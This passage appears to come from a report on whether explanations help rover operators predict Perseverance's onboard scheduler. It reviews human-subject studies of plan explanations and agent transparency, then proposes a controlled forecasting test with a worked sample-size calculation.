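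Another way to judge whether people value explanations is to see when they ask for them. Cortellessa, Giuliani and colleagues found in *Key Issues in Interactive Problem Solving* that people asked for explanations more often when problem solving had failed. This makes sense for someone trying to repair a plan, but it could distort their understanding of the planner. An operator who reads only about failures may learn many reasons why an activity can be dropped without learning how often a tight plan works. Crosscheck's failure notes could have the same effect, since they cover only activities that didn't fit.

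### Understanding the plan

Chakraborti and colleagues used a simulated search and rescue to test their method of correcting a person's beliefs. Each of 27 participants played the commander of a robot in a damaged building. The commander's map was out of date because rubble had blocked some passages and others had opened up. On each of 12 maps, the robot proposed a route, and the participant judged whether it was the best available or merely workable.

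A correct judgement earned 50 points and a wrong one lost 20. Participants could skip a map at no cost or pay 5 points for an explanation, which listed corrections to their map. The software randomly chose one of three kinds of explanation:

- every difference between the two maps;
- the smallest set of corrections that made the robot's route the best one;
- only the corrections that affected actions in the route, which showed that the route would work but did not always prove it was the best.

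Most participants who asked for an explanation judged the route correctly, whichever kind of explanation they received. Most also agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand. The route judgments make this better evidence than a satisfaction survey alone, because participants had to use what they had been told.

The experiment had no control group, because every participant could ask for explanations. With the first two kinds of explanation, the correct answer was always "best available", so someone who trusted the robot could have answered correctly without understanding the corrections. The third kind provides a better check, because on several maps the correct answer was that the route was merely workable, and participants generally got those right too. The preprint also gives 447 trials for one analysis, although 27 people and 12 maps should produce 324.

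Participants asked for explanations about a third of the time even when the route was already the best one on their own map. The scoring encouraged this, because asking for an explanation that settled the question earned 45 points. A participant with a probability *p* of being right without it could expect 50*p* − 20(1 − *p*) points, which exceeds 45 only when *p* is above about 93 per cent. On a mission, explanations take up an operator's time during a shift, so this rate of requests may not carry over.

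Participants made all these judgements about a route they could see and that had just been explained to them if they asked. To test prediction, the researchers could have given the robot a new destination in the same building and asked participants to draw the route they expected it to take. The smallest explanation might then have done worse than the full list, because it leaves out any blocked passage that didn't affect the first route.

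In a companion experiment, Chakraborti and colleagues had people write the explanations themselves. The 12 participants who were not told to be brief mostly listed every difference between the maps. Another 10, told to use as little information as possible, mostly gave the smallest sufficient set of differences. The researchers suggest that the first group may have preferred full lists because the lists were fairly short and there was no time limit. No one was asked to predict a route using either group's explanations.

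Contrastive explanations have a similar limit. In their 15-person study, Krarup and colleagues recorded which questions participants asked about plans, but not what participants learned from the answers. They also warn that the constraints a user adds while questioning a plan may not produce a satisfactory plan for a different starting state or goal. A user who arrives at a good plan this way may therefore have learned little that applies to later plans.

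### Better plans

*Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) compared people who received explanations with people who did not. Participants recruited online used planning software that could not achieve every goal at once. They chose which goals to enforce, and the software returned a plan or reported that none existed. They could then try a different set of goals.

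One group could also ask why a plan did not achieve a particular goal. The answer listed other goals participants would have to give up to achieve it. Each goal had a fixed score, and the researchers compared the best total participants had reached by each point in a 30-minute session. Participants earned £5 plus a bonus of up to £2.50 for finding good plans.

The experiment used three planning tasks, with 50 people in each group for every task. The last column gives *p*-values for the difference in mean score after 9, 18 and 30 minutes. A *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the explanations had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

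| Task | Main source of conflict | Minimal conflicts | *p*-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering packages | Fuel | 37 | 0.46, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Planning a family's afternoon | Opening and pick-up times | 25 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Planning for a Mars rover | Resources and times for sending data | 102 | 0.16, 0.65, 0.88 |

The group with explanations had the higher mean throughout all three tasks. The advantage was clear in the family task from early on and in the delivery task from about halfway. In the rover task it was never clear, and the other group had almost caught up by the end.

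Eifler and colleagues attribute the rover result partly to inexperience with the tool. With explanations, returning participants did better on this task than newcomers. The gap between participants with and without explanations was wider when only returning participants were counted, but the *p*-values were still 0.17, 0.50 and 0.40. Those comparisons involved fewer people, so they could easily have missed a real benefit.

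Participants rated the explanations about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness in all three tasks, including the rover task, where the explanations had no clear effect on the plans. A mission that relied on a questionnaire would have missed this difference between the rover task and the other two.

The way the researchers selected participants may have exaggerated the benefit. They removed people from the explanation group who never asked a question, but could not apply the same rule to the control group. People who don't explore an unfamiliar tool may also put less effort into planning, so excluding them from only one group could raise that group's average even if the explanations were useless. Eifler and colleagues report a dropout rate of 25 per cent among first-time users, which is high enough to affect the comparison. Comparing all participants in the groups originally assigned to them would avoid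 this problem.

A participant could also produce a better plan without being able to predict the planner. The answers stayed available throughout, so a participant could find out that two goals conflicted and drop one without learning why. The experiment came close to measuring prediction, because anyone who asks the planner to enforce a set of goals is roughly predicting that a plan exists. The share of those requests that failed would have been a rough score, but the paper doesn't report it.

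When people in the group without explanations were asked what explanations they would like, about 14 per cent raised questions about the rules of the task, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect. Answers to these questions could have helped them predict, because a rule like that applies to any delivery plan, whereas a list of conflicting goals applies only to the problem at hand.

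An earlier, smaller study in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* also suggested that these explanations were useful. Fouilhé and colleagues' 2026 experiment also used a family's afternoon as its planning task, so it was no more similar to spacecraft operations.

Research on uncrewed vehicles is closer to an operator's job. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, participants directed several vehicles with the help of a software agent. For each mission, the agent recommended a first-choice plan and a second-choice plan. Every participant worked at three levels of transparency, which differed in how much the display showed about the agent. The researchers measured performance, trust and workload.

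*Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) reports user tests of two interfaces, one for infantry working with a ground robot and one for managing a team of vehicles. As transparency increased, the people and software performed better together, and participants' trust became better calibrated, meaning they were better at relying on the agent when reliance was warranted. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) found that transparency could increase without adding to the operator's workload. Adding information about uncertainty did not increase trust further.

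Well-calibrated trust resembles prediction, because the operator has to judge whether a recommendation will work. But an operator preparing an uplink has to anticipate a schedule that the rover hasn't produced yet, which is more than evaluating two plans on a screen and choosing one.

### Predicting a robot's actions

*Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant used a smartphone to steer a small robot while a second robot acted on its own. Participants had to predict the second robot's actions and adapt to them.

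The researchers varied the planner rather than the explanation. In some trials the second robot followed an ordinary optimal plan, and in others it used a planner designed to let a person predict the rest of its actions from the first. Every participant worked with both planners, in varying order so that practice would not favour either.

Perseverance's mission also simplified the planner by fixing the order of activities in the first release. An experiment could test whether a simpler planner helps operators more than a better explanation of a complicated one.

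The experiment also shows why a prediction test needs a good range of cases. The researchers drew its four layouts from 15 they had tried online. The predictable planner had performed well overall, but online participants had predicted the ordinary planner more accurately in some layouts. A test based on one or two convenient plans could therefore give the wrong answer.

### Can students stand in for operators?

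Eifler and colleagues say that the ideal study would use experts, who are hard to recruit for basic research. Students and online participants make large experiments possible. These experiments can show that an explanation is confusing, or that one format is easier to use than another, before operators spend time on testing.

The size of any benefit is harder to generalise to other settings. In *A Framework for Designing and Evaluating Mixed-Initiative Optimization Systems*, a paper for a 2005 workshop at ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning, Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens argue that results generalise best to work with a similar domain and similar operator expertise. They advise researchers to describe the intended setting in detail, including how the team works together, who is accountable for the plan, and what is at stake.

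Expertise could make explanations more or less helpful. Experienced operators may already know most of what an explanation would tell them, so a tool that helps students a lot might help operators very little. But operators also know what a preheat is and why the rover sleeps, so they could learn more than students from a short technical note. The rover task gives some support to the second possibility, since people who had used the tool before did better. However, they had only one or two earlier sessions with it, much less experience than operators with years of mission work.

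Operators may also need to unlearn habits. Castano and colleagues designed their JPL study around the strong expectations that operators bring from conventional missions. An explanation could greatly help an operator who still expects the scheduler to wait for warmer hours, but not change the score of a student who never expected it to.

Students are reasonable participants for early rounds of testing, which aim to remove bad explanations and badly worded questions. Finding out whether explanations improve the predictions of a mission's own operators requires testing those operators or people with very similar training.

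### Why Perseverance's record can't settle it

The Onboard Planner has run for hundreds of sols, but that record can't isolate the effect of explanations because too much changed at once. Within a few months in 2023, the team went through flight school, rehearsed on a test rover, and began working with new tools and resident experts. The first schedules also kept activities in a fixed order. If operators found the rover easy to predict that autumn, any of these could be the reason.

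Comparing operators' forecasts before and after the restrictions were relaxed wouldn't show whether explanations helped. Suppose operators had forecast 80 per cent of start times correctly both under the fixed order and after the scheduler could reorder activities. Explanations might have made up for the harder task, but so might the months of practice operators had by then, or plans that had become more routine.

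None of the mission's published accounts reports how accurate its operators' forecasts were. The team can compare an approved plan with the as-run plan, but that comparison tests Copilot and the simulator, not the operators' forecasts. The archive would look the same whether an operator had correctly expected something different from the simulation or had accepted the timeline without any expectation.

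Operators could start recording their predictions with little effort. Before each uplink, someone could write down whether three borderline activities would run and roughly when, without looking at the simulation. The downlink would then show what the rover did. After a few months, the team would know how well its operators predict the rover's behavior and which activities surprise them. To learn whether explanations helped, the team would have to give them to some randomly chosen operators and withhold them from others.

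### A prediction test

A controlled test could use tools that the mission already has, in three stages:

1. **Learning.** All the operators study the same ten plans and the schedules that Copilot produced for them. One group can also open Crosscheck, with its failure notes and valid intervals. The control group sees only the display, for the same amount of time.
2. **Forecasting.** Everyone receives 20 new plans without schedules or explanations. Each plan has one marked activity. The operator predicts whether Copilot will place it or drop it and, if it is placed, when it will start.
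3. **Scoring.** The researchers run Copilot on the new plans. A forecast is correct if the operator predicted a drop that occurred, or gave a start time within 10 minutes of the real one.

The control group needs the display because operators can learn from schedules alone. After ten timelines, an operator may notice that most activities start as early as allowed. If the control group saw nothing, researchers would mistake what operators learned from the timelines for an effect of the explanations.

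For a first test, it is better to check operators' predictions against Copilot than against the rover. The researchers can tell operators exactly how long each activity will take and how warm the hardware will be, so a wrong prediction reflects a misunderstanding of the scheduler rather than unexpected durations or temperatures. They can also run Copilot on as many invented plans as they need. Later tests could use SSim, where activities overrun and the schedule changes partway through the sol.

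The choice of plans matters as much as the choice of participants. If the mission's nine-in-ten rule for start times is right, an operator could score about 90 per cent on an ordinary sample of plans by always answering "as early as allowed". The test therefore needs many activities that the scheduler drops or delays, and many close to the cutoff that the autonomy engineer described in the JPL study.

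Some of the new plans should resemble the ones that operators have studied, but with a change that exposes a misunderstanding. Suppose that in the learning stage, a 30-minute imaging activity had to finish by 15:00, but the drive before it ended at 15:15. An operator might conclude that imaging fits whenever the drive ends before the window closes. In the following plans, nothing else stands in the way of the imaging:

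| Drive ends | Window closes | Operator's rule predicts | Scheduler's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:25 | 15:00 | Imaging at 14:25 | Imaging at 14:25 |
| 14:55 | 15:00 | Imaging at 14:55 | Drops the imaging |
| 15:15 | 15:30 | Imaging at 15:15 | Drops the imaging |
| 15:15 | 15:45 | Imaging at 15:15 | Imaging at 15:15 |

The operator's rule fits the original failure but gets two of these four plans wrong, because the whole activity has to fit inside the window.

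The researchers should report the scores for drops and for start times separately. Crosscheck's notes deal with failures, so they might help operators predict drops but not start times. Operators could also state how sure they are of each prediction, because an explanation that makes people more confident without making them more accurate could do harm. Testing operators on a second set of plans a few weeks later would show whether the knowledge lasts.

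### How many operators it would take

Suppose the control group gets 60 per cent of its forecasts right, and the mission wants to detect a rise to 75 per cent. The researchers accept a 5 per cent chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist. They also want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. If every forecast were independent, the number needed in each group would be:

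*n* = [1.96√(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84√(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))]² ÷ (*b* − *a*)²

Here *a* is 0.60, *b* is 0.75 and *m* is their average, 0.675. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 per cent and 80 per cent requirements. The result is about 152 forecasts per group.

Eight operators making 20 forecasts each would provide 160 forecasts, but that would not be enough because forecasts by the same person aren't independent. Someone who misunderstands preheating, for example, will get several plans wrong for the same reason. If the correlation between one person's forecasts is 0.1, the required number must be multiplied by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1, or 2.9, which raises it from about 152 to about 441 forecasts per group. At 20 forecasts each, the test needs 23 operators per group, or 46 in all.

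The number depends heavily on how large an improvement the mission wants to detect:

| Rise in correct forecasts | Independent forecasts per group | Operators per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 65% | 1,471 | 214 |
| 60% to 70% | 356 | 52 |
| 60% to 75% | 152 | 23 |
| 60% to 80% | 82 | 12 |

A single mission could not detect a 5-point improvement this way. Asking each operator more questions doesn't help much. With a correlation of 0.1, detecting the 15-point rise would still take 19 operators per group at 40 forecasts each, and at least 16 per group however many forecasts they made. If the correlation were 0.3, the test with 20 forecasts each would need 51 operators per group. A small pilot would help researchers estimate the correlation before committing to a full test.

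Forty-six operators is a lot to recruit, but more than 150 staff attended Perseverance's flight school. If the test took two hours per person, the 46 operators would spend 92 hours on it in total. The JPL study had six participants, too few to have given a reliable answer even if the researchers had scored their forecasts. With three people in each group, one unusually good forecaster could have decided the result.

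Operators can't unlearn an explanation, so testing each of them both with and without explanations would mean starting everyone with the display alone. This design would seem to need fewer people, but any later improvement might just come from practice. The mission could instead test everyone at the start, give Crosscheck to a randomly chosen half, and test everyone again. The other half would get Crosscheck after the second test, so nobody would miss out on the training. Comparing each person's second score with their first would also account for some of the differences between individuals, which could reduce the number of operators needed.

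New team members would be the easiest to recruit because they have to learn the scheduler anyway. The results would apply best to other newcomers, so the mission would still need to test operators experienced with fixed sequences separately.
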